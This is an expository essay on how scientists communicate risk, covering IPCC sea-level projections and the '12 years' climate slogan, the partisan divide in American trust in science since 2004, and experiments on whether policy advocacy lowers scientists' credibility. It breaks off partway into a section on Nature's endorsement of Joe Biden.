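Sea level provided the best evidence that the IPCC's projections were too cautious. In 2001 the IPCC projected a rise of less than 2 millimeters a year, but from 1993 to 2006 the sea rose 3.3 millimeters a year. Arctic summer ice also shrank faster than the models had simulated. No IPCC projection had accounted for carbon from thawing permafrost, which holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

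The IPCC's 2007 report shows how an assessment can end up too low without anybody hiding anything. Satellites had recently shown parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than the models predicted. The IPCC could have used the models anyway with a warning, used rougher methods, or presented its figures as a probable lower bound. Instead it calculated what it could calculate well and assumed that the flow of the ice sheets would stay about the same. This gave a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 meters by 2100. Individual scientists soon gave estimates as high as two meters. The IPCC did warn that its models left out the full effects of changes in ice flow (quoted in RealClimate 2007), but people repeat a number more readily than the warning attached to it.

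Brysse and colleagues also describe a case in which scientists did raise an alarm. On February 3, 1992, NASA scientists warned that a large hole could open in the ozone layer over the Arctic that spring, after they measured high levels of the chemical that destroys ozone. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of deliberately creating a panic, and a scientist at another government agency suggested it was "Chicken Little research." A NASA spokesman said the agency would put out no more press releases "until we have a complete story to tell." In the winter of 2010–11, after unusually prolonged cold, an Arctic hole did form.

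Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which the left had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough. That difference could easily distort what scientists report. As with the slides in Douglas's dioxin example, if a missed danger is nine times as bad for the public as a false alarm, a scientist should speak up once the danger is more than 10 percent likely. But if the scientist personally suffers nine times as much for a false alarm as for a missed danger, his own threshold is 90 percent. A scientist who thinks the chance of danger is 50 percent then has good reason to protect himself by keeping quiet, even though the public would be better served if he spoke up.

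In interviews, two ozone scientists described a similar effect on climate assessments. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists' best guesses were often more pessimistic than what the IPCC published. Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC reports, thought the attacks on Ben Santer after the 1995 report had made later authors more cautious.

### Do scientists really prefer less drama?

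The evidence for a general bias toward understatement is mixed. In 2008 Pielke compared the IPCC's earlier projections with what had happened since. The first report's temperature projections were too high, and those of the next three reports, taken together, were about right. Sea level had risen faster than two of three earlier reports projected, but more slowly than the first report's middle estimate. If fear of drama had lowered every projection, it should also have lowered those for temperature, which critics of climate science attacked most, but it mostly did not.

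RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, questioned both Hansen's and Brysse's arguments, suggesting that their examples showed a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. This explanation fits the 2007 sea level projection well. Even scientists who fear no one will understate the danger if they leave out whatever they cannot calculate and the missing processes mostly make things worse, as faster ice flow and thawing permafrost do.

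Both explanations can be true, and two interviews cannot show how much fear contributed. Brysse and colleagues also had few projections to work with, and some of the checks they cite used much of the same data. One coauthor, Michael Oppenheimer, had already criticized how the IPCC handled the ice sheets.

A *New York Times* op-ed stretched the idea much further, claiming that scientists had badly underestimated climate change. Scientists reviewed it in Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, where Alexis Berg of Harvard replied that climate scientists had made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s. The record seems to support the narrower claim that assessments understated some important effects, particularly on ice and sea level, but got the overall warming about right.

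### How a range became "12 years"

In October 2018 the IPCC published a special report on limiting global warming to 1.5°C above late-19th-century levels. By the following spring, protesters were saying that the IPCC had given the world 12 years. The media also had a part in creating that number. The University of Oxford's *Twelve years to climate disaster?* attributes the report's fame to media reports of a 12-year limit.

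The Oxford physicist Myles Allen had been a lead author of the relevant chapter. In *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric* (2019), he explained that the slogan could mean either that climate chaos would begin in 12 years or that people had 12 years to prevent it. He considered both readings misleading.

The first meaning comes from an estimate of when warming would reach 1.5°C. If the world has already warmed by *T* degrees and is warming by *r* degrees per decade, it will get there in (1.5 − *T*)/*r* decades. Allen's best estimate was 1°C of warming so far and slightly more than 0.2°C per decade, which gives a date around 2040. But warming could already have been 1.2°C and the rate 0.25°C per decade, in which case it would take 12 years. The report's likely range was 12 to 34 years, and the slogan included only the lower figure.

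The 2030 deadline also made a temperature limit sound like a point of sudden catastrophe. Allen wrote that another quarter of a degree of warming by 2030 would not feel like Armageddon to most of the teenagers on strike, and he wondered what they would think then. He asked people to "stop saying something globally bad is going to happen in 2030." He said that bad things were already happening and that every half degree mattered.

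The second meaning comes from the report's scenarios for cutting emissions. In those with a one-in-two to two-in-three chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C, the world roughly halved its emissions by 2030. Those cuts had to begin immediately, so the scenarios were a poor basis for saying that anyone had 12 years to act. Cutting emissions would still matter if the world missed the target, because each further year of emissions would add about 40 billion tons of carbon dioxide that someone would have to remove later.

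Campaigners had good reasons to want a date, since governments cannot tell from "Every half degree matters" what to do this year and can easily put off a distant goal. But a deadline can discredit the people who set it. Future Earth's *What Is To Be Done about Doomsday?* (2019) described a worry that skeptics would use the slogan against the science if 2030 approached and the world still seemed fairly safe. That date is now only a few years away, although the IPCC never made the claim that skeptics would be refuting.

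Tax Research UK's *Why Myles Allen is wrong* (2019) criticized Allen's correction for saying nothing about tipping points, changes in the climate that become self-sustaining once they start. The objection has some merit, since his image of gradually worsening harm could mislead people if a large change happens abruptly. But the possibility of tipping points does not show that one will be crossed at 1.5°C or in 2030.

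### Keeping the warning and the evidence together

Scientists and campaigners will keep disagreeing to some extent about how urgent to sound, because they are penalized for different mistakes, but they can make the disagreement less damaging.

Stating a range helps, but the "12 years" slogan shows that people may repeat only the more frightening end. Including a best estimate makes this harder. The 2007 sea level projection also suggests stating a number and what it leaves out in the same sentence.

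Some honest estimates have ranges too wide to help much. One forum post, *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, gives a 90 percent range of 0.004 to 4°C, a thousandfold difference, for the cooling after the next large nuclear conflict. The post estimates an average of 75,000 deaths a year from nuclear winter, but says that a 1 percent yearly chance of killing billions would raise the average to tens of millions. Because the average depends mostly on the worst cases, scientists should report how likely they think those cases are and which assumptions produce them, rather than leave them out to seem moderate.

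It also helps to keep scientific findings separate from policy demands. Allen (2019) wrote in *The Green New Deal* that many climate scientists were uncomfortable with the implication that "the science dictates" a very specific policy. Sagan could have said that smoke from burning cities might cool the planet, and argued separately that any such risk was a reason to cut arsenals. A better climate model would then have changed the first claim without refuting the second.

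Correcting allies in public is probably the hardest of these practices. Allen supported the school strikes, and he knew that when scientists criticize an environmental slogan, people use their words "to dismiss the entire issue." But opponents may find the mistake anyway, as Jastrow did with the Union of Concerned Scientists' figure of 2,400 satellites, and then explain its significance on their own terms. Stephen Schneider, whose 1986 article had toned down claims about nuclear winter, later described the conflict between being effective and being honest as a "double ethical bind" and hoped that scientists could be both. Critics often quoted only his remark about having to "offer up scary scenarios."

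Allen corrected the slogan but told the strikers they were right to be angry. He suggested that they instead ask their parents to put £200 into a trust fund for every ton of carbon dioxide the parents had emitted the year before, to pay for cleaning it up. Two years later, in *COP26*, Allen (2021) told them that they seemed to have had more impact in a couple of years than he had in three decades.

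## How did American science organizations come to be seen as partisan?

In 1974, conservatives had more trust in science than any other ideological group in the United States, according to The Journalist's Resource. In Pew Research Center's latest survey, published in January 2026, 90 percent of Democrats but only 65 percent of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's best interests. This is an example of partisan sorting, in which trust in an institution, or membership of it, comes to line up with party.

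Scientists' organizations also became more openly involved in party politics. They had mostly criticized particular weapons, reactors and policies, but in 2004 the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) accused a whole administration of abusing science, and some prominent scientists then endorsed the president's opponent. The dates fit badly with the idea that this involvement caused the partisan gap, which began to open in the 1990s and seems to have grown most during the COVID-19 pandemic.

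### The 2004 statement on scientific integrity

On February 18, 2004, 62 prominent scientists, 20 of them Nobel laureates, accused George W. Bush's administration of manipulating how science entered its decisions. In a statement available as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *2004 Scientist Statement on Restoring Scientific Integrity to Federal Policy Making* (2008), they said the administration had put unqualified people on advisory committees, disbanded other committees and censored the government's own scientists. They conceded that earlier administrations had sometimes done such things, "but not so systematically nor on so wide a front."

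UCS released a report of specific cases on the same day. By July more than 4,000 scientists had signed the statement, according to UCS's follow-up report, *Scientific Integrity in Policy Making* (Shulman, 2004). The total reached 15,000 within four years.

The statement's drafters tried hard not to sound like Democrats. It began with the first President Bush's praise for the "impartial perspective of science," credited him and Richard Nixon with clean air laws, and quoted Russell Train, who had run the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under Nixon and Gerald Ford. It asked for new laws and didn't tell anyone how to vote. But it came out less than nine months before a presidential election, and anyone who agreed with it would probably think worse of the president.

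John Marburger, a physicist and Bush's science adviser, answered the same day. In *Statement from President Bush's Science Advisor* (Marburger, 2004), he complained that many of the criticisms had already come from "partisan political figures and advocacy organizations." That was a reason to check the charges, but it didn't answer them. In April he sent Congress a 20-page rebuttal.

### Which charges stood?

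No neutral investigator seems to have ruled on the whole list, and the charges varied in quality. The one about the EPA's climate findings holds up best because the Union of Concerned Scientists had an internal EPA memo, which it reprinted in *Scientific Integrity in Policymaking* (2004). The memo concerned the White House's edits to the climate section of a report on the environment that the EPA drafted in 2003. Officials wanted to delete a 1,000-year temperature record and any reference to a National Academy of Sciences review that the White House itself had requested, and to add a study partly funded by the American Petroleum Institute. According to the memo, the edited section "no longer accurately represents scientific consensus on climate change." EPA officials dropped the section instead of publishing it in that form.

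The Bush administration's *Administration Summary Response* (2004) gives a different account. It says that after a standard review, the EPA decided to refer readers to a 205-page climate research plan, due a month later, instead of printing its own four pages. This may be part of the explanation, but the response says only that reviewers had "many comments", not what they asked for.

UCS overstated another charge. The statement said the administration had suppressed an EPA study of a clean air bill that competed with the president's own, Clear Skies. The EPA gave senators its cost estimate in early summer 2003 and its benefit estimate that October. UCS acknowledged in a revised edition of its report that the senators eventually got the analysis, after the press had published its main findings. "Delayed" would have been more accurate than "suppressed," though the delay looks suspicious. *The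 Administration's Assault on Climate Change Science* (2005), a fact sheet by the Democratic minority staff of the House Committee on Government Reform, says the analysis projected that the rival bill would save 17,800 more lives. It also repeats a press report that a senior EPA official had asked, "How can we justify Clear Skies if this gets out?"

On some points the administration conceded part of the charge or avoided it. It admitted that a proposed rule had copied passages from memos submitted as public comments and called this "unfortunate," but said the passages had no bearing on the science. UCS had also reported that a nominee to the Army's science board lost the post because he had given money to John McCain's presidential campaign. The administration did not deny this, but answered that the Army may turn down nominees "for various reasons."

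Other examples were weaker. UCS printed an Agriculture Department list of 28 "sensitive" subjects, from dioxin to boll weevils, on which the department's scientists needed approval from headquarters before publishing. The administration replied that the department had required such reviews for at least 20 years. If so, the list may be objectionable, but it is poor evidence that Bush had started something new. UCS also corrected several of its own small errors within six weeks. Moulton (2004), a critic of the administration, notes in *White House Denies Meddling with Science* that Marburger also admitted a few minor mistakes.

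UCS had the most trouble supporting its claim that the abuses were unprecedented. It relied mainly on quotations from former officials. Several had served Republican presidents, so they were hard to dismiss as Democrats, but the administration rightly objected that these were opinions rather than incidents. To show that Bush was worse than his predecessors, someone would have had to count incidents the same way under several presidents.

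A more neutral investigation later found a similar problem at NASA. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Summary Regarding Allegations that NASA Suppressed Climate Change Science* (2008), which draws on interviews with 59 witnesses, concluded that from fall 2004 to early 2006 the headquarters press office had "reduced, marginalized, or mischaracterized" climate science in news releases and in dealings with reporters. In December 2005 the office refused to let James Hansen give a radio interview, partly because it worried that he would talk about policy. But the investigators found no credible evidence that senior officials at NASA or elsewhere in the administration had ordered any of this, or that anyone had interfered with the research itself. These events came after UCS's charges and so cannot confirm them, but they show that political appointees could distort what the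 public heard from a science agency without the president's involvement.

### From criticism to endorsements

On June 21, 2004, 48 Nobel laureates endorsed John Kerry, the Democratic candidate for president. Physics Today's *Push for Kerry by Scientists Draws Republican Ire* (2004) reports that the physicist Burton Richter, who helped organize the letter, said the laureates were not working with the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS). But Henry Kelly, the president of the Federation of American Scientists, was also an organizer, and two more organizers, Harold Varmus and Mario Molina, also appear on UCS's list of signers. Voters who did not read the news closely could easily have confused the two campaigns.

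Representative Nick Smith, a Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on research, called the laureates "passionate liberal ideologues." When UCS published its follow-up report in July, he pointed out that the singer Barbra Streisand's foundation had helped to pay for it and described the signers as "liberal activists who also happen to be famous scientists." He was right about the funding, which UCS had disclosed in the report, but it had no bearing on whether the EPA memo was genuine.

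Richter was an awkward target for Smith because he had published an article supporting Bush's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol. Vice President Dick Cheney's office said that 16 of the 48 laureates had given money to Democrats at some point. Richter answered that 32 had not. It is hard to conclude much from either number without knowing how many of the laureates had given to Republicans.

Varmus, a former director of the National Institutes of Health, gave Smith's charge more support. He said he backed Kerry partly because of how the administration handled science, but also because of its social and economic policies and the Iraq war. Some of his colleagues wanted to talk only about science, but Varmus said, "I feel strongly enough that I don't care what other people think." He was open about his reasons, unlike Pielke's stealth advocates, but as a Nobel laureate in medicine he had no special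 authority on Iraq.

Even the disputes about science policy were partly about values. The laureates wrote that Bush had ignored unbiased scientific advice. In the Los Angeles Times' *Kerry Urges Research Based on 'Facts, Not Fear'*, a Bush campaign spokesman replied that embryonic stem cell research raised "profound moral and ethical questions." His objection was reasonable, because biologists can explain what the cells might cure but have no special authority on what people owe an embryo. The administration also said it had raised federal research spending by 44 percent. Its critics replied that most of the new money went to defense.

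In the fall of 2004, ten Nobel laureates belonged to the campaign group Scientists and Engineers for Change. One of them, the Johns Hopkins chemist Peter Agre, toured the country giving talks and told Minnesota Public Radio (2004) that, with so much more interest on one side than the other, people should conclude that the scientists were not "irrational hotheads." A Republican could have taken the same imbalance as evidence that scientists were Democrats.

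In 2006 a similar group, Scientists and Engineers for America, described itself as nonpartisan and set out to help elect politicians who respected evidence. Two years later the laureates released another letter, with more signatures. Salon's *76 American Nobel Prize winners endorse Obama* (2008) reports that it praised Barack Obama and criticized the outgoing administration's treatment of science.

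### Marches, magazines and dissent letters

On April 22, 2017, three months after Donald Trump took office, people joined the March for Science in Washington and hundreds of other cities. The organizers said the march was political but not partisan. Scientists disagreed beforehand about whether that was possible. The geologist Robert Young argued in the *New York Times* that the march would politicize science and encourage people to see scientists as one more interest group. Supporters thought scientists would lose more by keeping quiet while the government cut their budgets and ignored their findings. The organizers rewrote their statement on diversity several times, because some scientists thought the march had too much identity politics and others too little.

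The political scientist Matthew Motta surveyed the same people shortly before and after the march. Liberals felt warmer toward scientists afterward and conservatives felt colder, while opinions of scientific research hardly changed. These results can't be due to a different mix of respondents, but Motta had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the march, so other news from those weeks may have contributed. His respondents were online volunteers, not a random sample of Americans, and he couldn't tell from the study whether the effect lasted.

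Pew's surveys suggest that the march did no large, lasting damage to overall trust in scientists. Yeager reports in *The Public's Trust in Scientists Rises, Pew Poll Shows* that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists rose from 78 percent in 2016 to 86 percent in January 2019. Motta's finding could still be correct, because colder attitudes among conservatives and warmer attitudes among liberals can cancel out in a national total.

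Other groups openly took sides. 314 Action, which the chemist Shaughnessy Naughton founded in 2016, recruits scientists to run for office as Democrats and raises money for them. In 2020 *Scientific American* made its first presidential endorsement in 175 years, for Joe Biden. The journal *Nature* endorsed him too, and researchers later used its endorsement to test how endorsements affect readers' trust. Both endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024. Neither publication is a scientists' organization, but readers may not make that distinction.

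The second Trump administration made large cuts to research grants and agency staff. On March 7, 2025, scientists held Stand Up for Science rallies in Washington and other cities. That summer, employees of the National Institutes of Health, the EPA and NASA published letters of dissent against their own agencies' policies. The EPA put about 140 of the signers on leave.

The letters resembled UCS's 2004 statement more than the laureates' endorsements, because the employees complained about their agencies' actions and did not tell anyone how to vote. But people who protest against a government will look like supporters of the other party as long as that government is in power. An organization can best show otherwise by criticizing the next government by the same standards, as UCS did on reactor safety when it objected to the Biden administration's plan for new nuclear plants.

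### What the surveys show

Gauchat's *Politicization of Science in the Public Sphere* (2012) is the usual evidence for a long decline in conservatives' trust in science. He analyzed more than 30,500 answers to the General Social Survey, a national survey that has asked about confidence in institutions since the 1970s. The share of conservatives with "a great deal" of confidence in the scientific community fell from 48 percent in 1974 to 35 percent in 2010. WGBH (2012) quotes him saying the declines "appear to be long-term rather than abrupt."

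The Cultural Cognition Project, which studies how group values shape beliefs about risk, objected that his analysis depends entirely on one answer to one question. Conservatives who moved from "a great deal" of confidence to "only some" count toward the decline, though they may still have trusted scientists more than they trusted most other public figures. This is a good reason not to say that conservatives turned against science. *The surprising truth about trust in science* supports the objection, reporting that the share of Americans with at least some confidence in the scientific community stayed above 80 percent from 1973 to 2024, although the share with a great deal of confidence fell sharply in 2022.

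Gallup's figures also show that Republicans used to have more confidence in science than Democrats. In 1975, 72 percent of Republicans and 67 percent of Democrats had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in science. By 2021, that had changed to 45 percent of Republicans and 79 percent of Democrats.

Pew's overall figure fell from 87 percent in April 2020 to 73 percent in 2023, then rose to 76 percent in October 2024, according to Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024). It was 77 percent in the survey published in January 2026. Most of the drop since 2020 must have been among Republicans. If Democrats were already at about 90 percent in April 2020 and each party had about half the public, Republicans must have been at about 84 percent. They are now at 65, so the gap between the parties would have grown from about 6 points to 25. Pew Research Center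 (2026) says the gap has been broadly similar in every survey since 2021.

Average levels of trust can also hide distrust on particular subjects. *Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026) cites a survey of almost 72,000 people in 68 countries that found moderately high trust in scientists, but argues that this coexists with "pockets" of distrust where people reject specific advice. For example, only about 48 percent of Americans attribute global warming mostly to human activity, and that figure has hardly changed since 2016.

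### Did scientists move, or did the parties?

There is good evidence that scientists favor Democrats. In a 2009 Pew survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, 55 percent called themselves Democrats and 6 percent Republicans. A 2022 study by Alexander Kaurov, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues found that less than 10 percent of scientists' political donations had gone to Republicans in recent years. Before 2000, the money was more evenly divided.

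This trend could mean that scientists moved to the left, but scientists whose opinions stayed the same might also have stopped giving to a party that had changed. Kaurov and colleagues thought changes in the Republican Party explained the trend better than changes among scientists did. Oreskes had made roughly the same argument in *Merchants of Doubt*. Donation records cannot settle the question because they don't include people's reasons for giving. Donors are also probably more partisan than other scientists.

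Cofnas, Carl and Woodley of Menie put more of the responsibility on scientists. In *Does Activism in Social Science Explain Conservatives' Distrust of Scientists?*, they suggest that conservatives lost trust because scientists in some fields, particularly social science, increasingly acted as liberal activists. They point out that the General Social Survey measures confidence in scientists, not in science, so a conservative could lose confidence in scientists while still believing in the scientific method. Motta's results fit this distinction well.

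But activism alone can't be the explanation. The Federation of American Scientists had lobbied since 1945. The Union of Concerned Scientists had attacked the Atomic Energy Commission in public hearings in 1972 and 1973, and radical scientists had disrupted their own profession's meetings. Yet in 1974 conservatives still had more confidence in science than any other political group. Cofnas and colleagues could answer that there is much more activism now, or that activism takes years to affect opinion.

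Gauchat emphasized changes among conservatives, saying in Live Science's *Conservatives Losing Trust in Science, Study Finds* that being a conservative had come to mean "looking for alternatives" to mainstream ideas and sources of knowledge, including science. The Cultural Cognition Project notes that liberals and conservatives hardly differed in their trust in science until about the last 15 years of his data, so the gap began in the mid-1990s. In 1995 a Republican Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on technical questions, and a year later Frederick Seitz attacked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The party had changed a good deal since 1970, when Nixon signed the Clean Air Act.

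Conservative talk radio was also growing in the mid-1990s, and Fox News went on the air then, so the media could explain the timing equally well. Voters don't follow most scientific disputes, and many take their opinions from politicians and commentators they already trust. Psychologists have found that people tend to recognize someone as an expert when that person's conclusions suit their own group, much like the reader in 1958 who chose Teller over Pauling because Pauling leaned to the left.

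Sorting can also widen the gap without anyone changing their mind about science. Suppose that 48 out of 100 conservatives have a great deal of confidence in scientists. Over time, ten of those 48 start to call themselves moderates, and ten people with little confidence start to call themselves conservatives. Now only 38 out of 100 conservatives have a great deal of confidence. Gauchat's data come from different people each year, so researchers cannot use them to distinguish this kind of sorting from a real loss of trust.

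The best evidence that people take cues from their party comes from another question in Pew's 2026 report, about whether the United States is losing ground to other countries in science. The Spokesman-Review reports that 65 percent of Democrats think it is, up 28 points since 2023, compared with 32 percent of Republicans, down 12 points. In 2023, Republicans were the more worried party, by 44 percent to 37. The condition of American science may have changed in under three years, but that can't explain why the two parties moved in opposite directions. Republicans became less worried after their party took power. Democrats could point to real cuts in research, so their answers are less clearly partisan.

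### What the timing can show

The gap opened before the 2004 statement, the laureates' endorsements and the March for Science, so none of them can have started it, though any of them could have widened it. The largest change seems to have come in 2020 and 2021, when scientists were advising governments on masks, school closures and vaccines, and some of them made mistakes in public. *Nature* and *Scientific American* endorsed Biden during the same period. Because the surveys were taken months apart, they can't separate the effect of the endorsements from the effect of the pandemic.

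The protests of 2025 are a slightly better test because they came between two of Pew's surveys, and each party's confidence in scientists was about the same afterward. But the rallies and dissent letters could have lowered Republicans' confidence by 2 points without the surveys detecting it. Pew's margin of error was 1.7 points for all 5,111 adults in the newer survey, which works out to about 2.4 points for one party and about 3 points for a change within one party since the larger 2024 survey.

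Many Republicans still support science funding despite their lower confidence in scientists. A Pew researcher told Scientific American that his surveys have consistently found widespread support for it in both parties, and lawmakers from both have tried to restore some of the money the administration cut.

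## Does advocacy make the public trust scientists less?

Opinion surveys taken years apart can't show how much advocacy by scientists lowers trust in them, because political parties and the news media also changed over those years. Experiments give better evidence. Researchers randomly assign people to read either a neutral message from a scientist or one that takes a side, then ask how much they trust the scientist. If the groups are large, a clear difference between their answers most likely comes from the message.

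Experiments so far suggest that scientists who recommend a policy usually lose little or no credibility and sometimes gain some. Scientists and journals that side with a party or candidate can lose a lot of credibility, mostly among people who support the other side.

Van Sebille and colleagues cite a survey in which 58 percent of scientists were willing to engage in advocacy but only 29 percent did so. One reason scientists give for holding back is fear of losing credibility.

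### Dr. Wilson's Facebook post

John Kotcher had worked for four years as a communications officer at the National Academy of Sciences, where he saw firsthand the fear that advocacy makes the public trust scientists less. In the summer of 2014, he and colleagues at George Mason University tested this in an experiment, which they published in 2017. One of them describes it in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* The sample was 1,235 American adults, according to IFLScience's *Scientists shouldn't be too scared of the public when discussing climate change*.

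Each participant read a short biography of an invented scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about his work. In the most neutral version, he reported recent evidence, such as carbon dioxide passing 400 parts per million. In another, he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, much as Pielke's honest broker would. In others, he called for action on climate change without saying what kind, asked for limits on emissions from coal plants, or recommended building more nuclear plants.

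According to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*, Wilson's credibility fell only when he recommended nuclear plants, and the drop was slight. Ratings of scientists in general hardly changed.

Skeptical Science, a climate website, points out that nuclear plants were relatively unpopular with the American public. That seems to explain readers' reaction to Wilson better than party does. Republicans have usually liked nuclear power more than Democrats have, so readers were probably not marking him down for sounding liberal. Conservatives rated him lower than other readers did in every case, including when he only reported evidence.

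The study could have missed small losses. If the groups were of equal size, about 200 people read each version. With groups that small, researchers will often miss differences smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. It is safer to conclude only that most of these posts did no large harm.

The posts were also mild. Participants thought all six posts were more scientific than political, and none mentioned a party. The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings in a commentary on the study, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), but warned that they should "not be mistaken as a green light" for scientists to say anything they liked.

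### Hand washing and compulsory flu shots

Some of the same researchers then tested whether it matters how controversial a proposal is. For *Controversy matters* (2017), Beall, Myers and colleagues surveyed 2,453 Americans in the fall of 2015. Each read an excerpt from a newspaper op-ed by Dr. Wilson, this time presented as an expert on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. For each subject, one version only described the danger, a second added a mild proposal, and a third added a controversial one. In the flu op-eds, the mild proposal was a law requiring signs about hand washing in restaurants and public buildings, and the controversial one was a law requiring every American to get a yearly flu shot.

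Readers rated Wilson on an eight-point scale. The differences below are between each proposal and the version that only described the danger. They come from a correction that Beall, Myers and colleagues (2019) published after finding errors in their data. The correction did not change their conclusions.

| Subject | Mild proposal | Controversial proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | −0.17 |
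| Severe weather | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Climate change | +0.30 | −0.01 |

Only four of these differences were statistically significant: the loss for compulsory flu shots, both gains on severe weather, and the gain for the mild climate proposal, a tax rebate for solar panels. The gains are less certain than the loss, because the study made eight comparisons and each gain passed only the usual 5% threshold, which a comparison with no real effect will pass 1 time in 20.

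Controversy alone does not explain the results. On a five-point scale, readers rated the controversial climate proposal at 3.51 for controversy, almost as high as compulsory flu shots at 3.64, yet Wilson lost no credibility by making it. He gained credibility by proposing limits on building along the coast. Beall and colleagues suggest this is because compulsory shots would affect everyone, while few people own coastal property. This is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

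They also asked readers why they thought Wilson had written the op-ed. Readers who believed he wanted to serve the public found him more credible, and those who suspected self-promotion found him less credible. Thinking that he wanted to persuade people did not make him less credible on any subject. But people who already like a speaker tend to assume good motives, so these answers can't show whether readers judged his motives or his credibility first.

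An older experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney, which Beall and colleagues describe, is more informative because the researchers influenced what people expected. They led some participants to believe that climate scientists mainly want to inform, and others to believe that they mainly want to persuade. A persuasive message raised trust among people who expected persuasion and lowered it among those who expected information. An informative message lowered trust among people who expected persuasion. This supports Pielke's complaint about stealth advocates, because readers seem to object more to advocacy when the scientist has led them to expect something else.

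### The professor who removed his garden tiles

The Dutch experiment by van Sebille and colleagues used a longer and more realistic text. It was based on an answer about how paved and planted gardens affect a city's climate, from KlimaatHelpdesk, a website where scientists answer the public's questions. The neutral version explained that plants keep cities cooler and help with floods and drought. The advocate's version added about a hundred words in which the invented author, Professor Ben van Weel, said the government should do more to encourage green gardens and told readers to "get rid of those garden tiles!" Half the readers of each version saw a bar chart and half saw a photograph. The analysis covers 996 people, in four groups of about 250, from a panel chosen to resemble the Dutch adult population.

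The four groups gave van Weel average scores between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7. A test of all four together found a difference that chance alone would produce less than 4 percent of the time. Comparing every pair of groups takes six tests, which without correction would turn up at least one false difference about a fifth of the time. But after the researchers corrected for this, no pair differed significantly.

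When the researchers ignored the pictures and compared only the two texts, the advocate scored higher (*p* = 0.005). This comparison deserves more weight than the failure of the six pairs because it is closer to what they set out to study and uses groups of about 500 instead of 250. However, their figures imply a gain of only about 0.16 points on the seven-point scale.

It is less clear that advocacy caused the gain. The advocate, van Weel, also wrote that he had taken the tiles out of his own garden and made a hollow to collect rainwater. Other research has found that climate scientists lose credibility when their own carbon footprint is high, so readers may have found van Weel more credible because he followed his own advice. He gained most on the statement about whether he was sensitive, which fits that explanation. However, an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found that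 personal writing had only a limited effect on an author's credibility.

The subject also made advocacy easy, because few people have strong political feelings about garden tiles. Both versions presented removing them as good for the climate in the title. Van Sebille disclosed that he is an ambassador for KlimaatHelpdesk. Overall, the advocate's readers were no more likely than the others to feel called to do something about their own gardens, so his extra credibility does not seem to have given him much influence.

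### How an average can hide polarization

Before reading anything, the Dutch participants answered three questions about how much climate change concerned them. Those with little concern tended to rate the advocate lower than the neutral author, and those with a lot of concern tended to rate him higher. The pattern was weak (*p* = 0.029), but it suggests that a reassuring average could hide lower ratings among people with little concern.

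Suppose that after a scientist advocates a policy, 70 percent of readers raise their rating of him by 0.3 points and 30 percent lower theirs by 0.5. The average rises by 0.06 points (0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.5), so a researcher who looked only at the average would report that advocacy did no harm. But if the first group began at 5.5 and the second at 4.5, they are now at 5.8 and 4.0, and the gap between them has grown from 1.0 to 1.8.

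Whether average credibility rises or falls depends on the audience. With the same two reactions, it rises if more than 62.5 percent of readers are sympathetic and falls if fewer are. An advocate who speaks mostly to friendly audiences could therefore gain credibility on average for years while losing it with everyone else.

This is a serious problem for a credibility anchor, a group that a coalition relies on to reach people who distrust the coalition. Such a group is useful mainly for reaching the 30 percent, so a loss of half a point among them may do the coalition more harm than a gain of 0.3 points among people who already agreed does good.

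Not every study found polarization. Beall and colleagues compared how liberals and conservatives reacted to Wilson's proposals and found few differences, none of which explained their results. However, with about 200 readers for each version, they would have had trouble detecting a modest difference.

### What people say they want from scientists

In surveys, most people approve of advocacy by scientists. In *Majority of German citizens, US citizens and climate scientists support policy advocacy* (2021), Cologna, Knutti and colleagues found that 74 percent of Americans and 70 percent of Germans thought climate scientists should actively advocate specific climate policies. One of the researchers, Naomi Oreskes, has defended climate scientists against their critics.

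People also expected advocacy to make a hypothetical scientist seem less objective, but not less honest or trustworthy, and more likely to be acting in society's interest. This matters for the experiments with Dr. Wilson and Professor van Weel, because their credibility scores do not measure whether the scientist seems impartial. Critics of advocacy worry most about impartiality, so those scores may miss part of the damage.

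According to van Sebille and colleagues, majorities in almost all of the 68 countries in the 2025 survey of trust in scientists wanted scientists to be involved in policymaking. But someone may want scientists to sit on an official committee and answer questions as science arbiters, and still dislike seeing them campaign.

German surveys described in *An anchor in troubled times* suggest that many people distinguish between basing political decisions on science and having scientists get involved in politics. The share who agreed that political decisions should rest on science rose from 56 percent in September 2019 to 81 percent in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Agreement that "it is not up to scientists to get involved in politics" also rose significantly. The change in subject may explain some of this, because the 2019 question was about climate change and the later ones were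 about the coronavirus.

People who say in a survey that they favor advocacy by scientists may not approve of it in an actual case, because they can answer the survey while imagining a scientist who advocates something they like.

### *Nature* endorses Joe Biden

The clearest evidence of damage to trust comes from a study of a journal's endorsement of a presidential candidate. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, surveyed 4,260 Americans in July and August 2021. Half read a short summary of *Nature*'s 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden, including its criticism of Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic. The other half read about the journal's new visual design. The analysis left out people who supported neither candidate.

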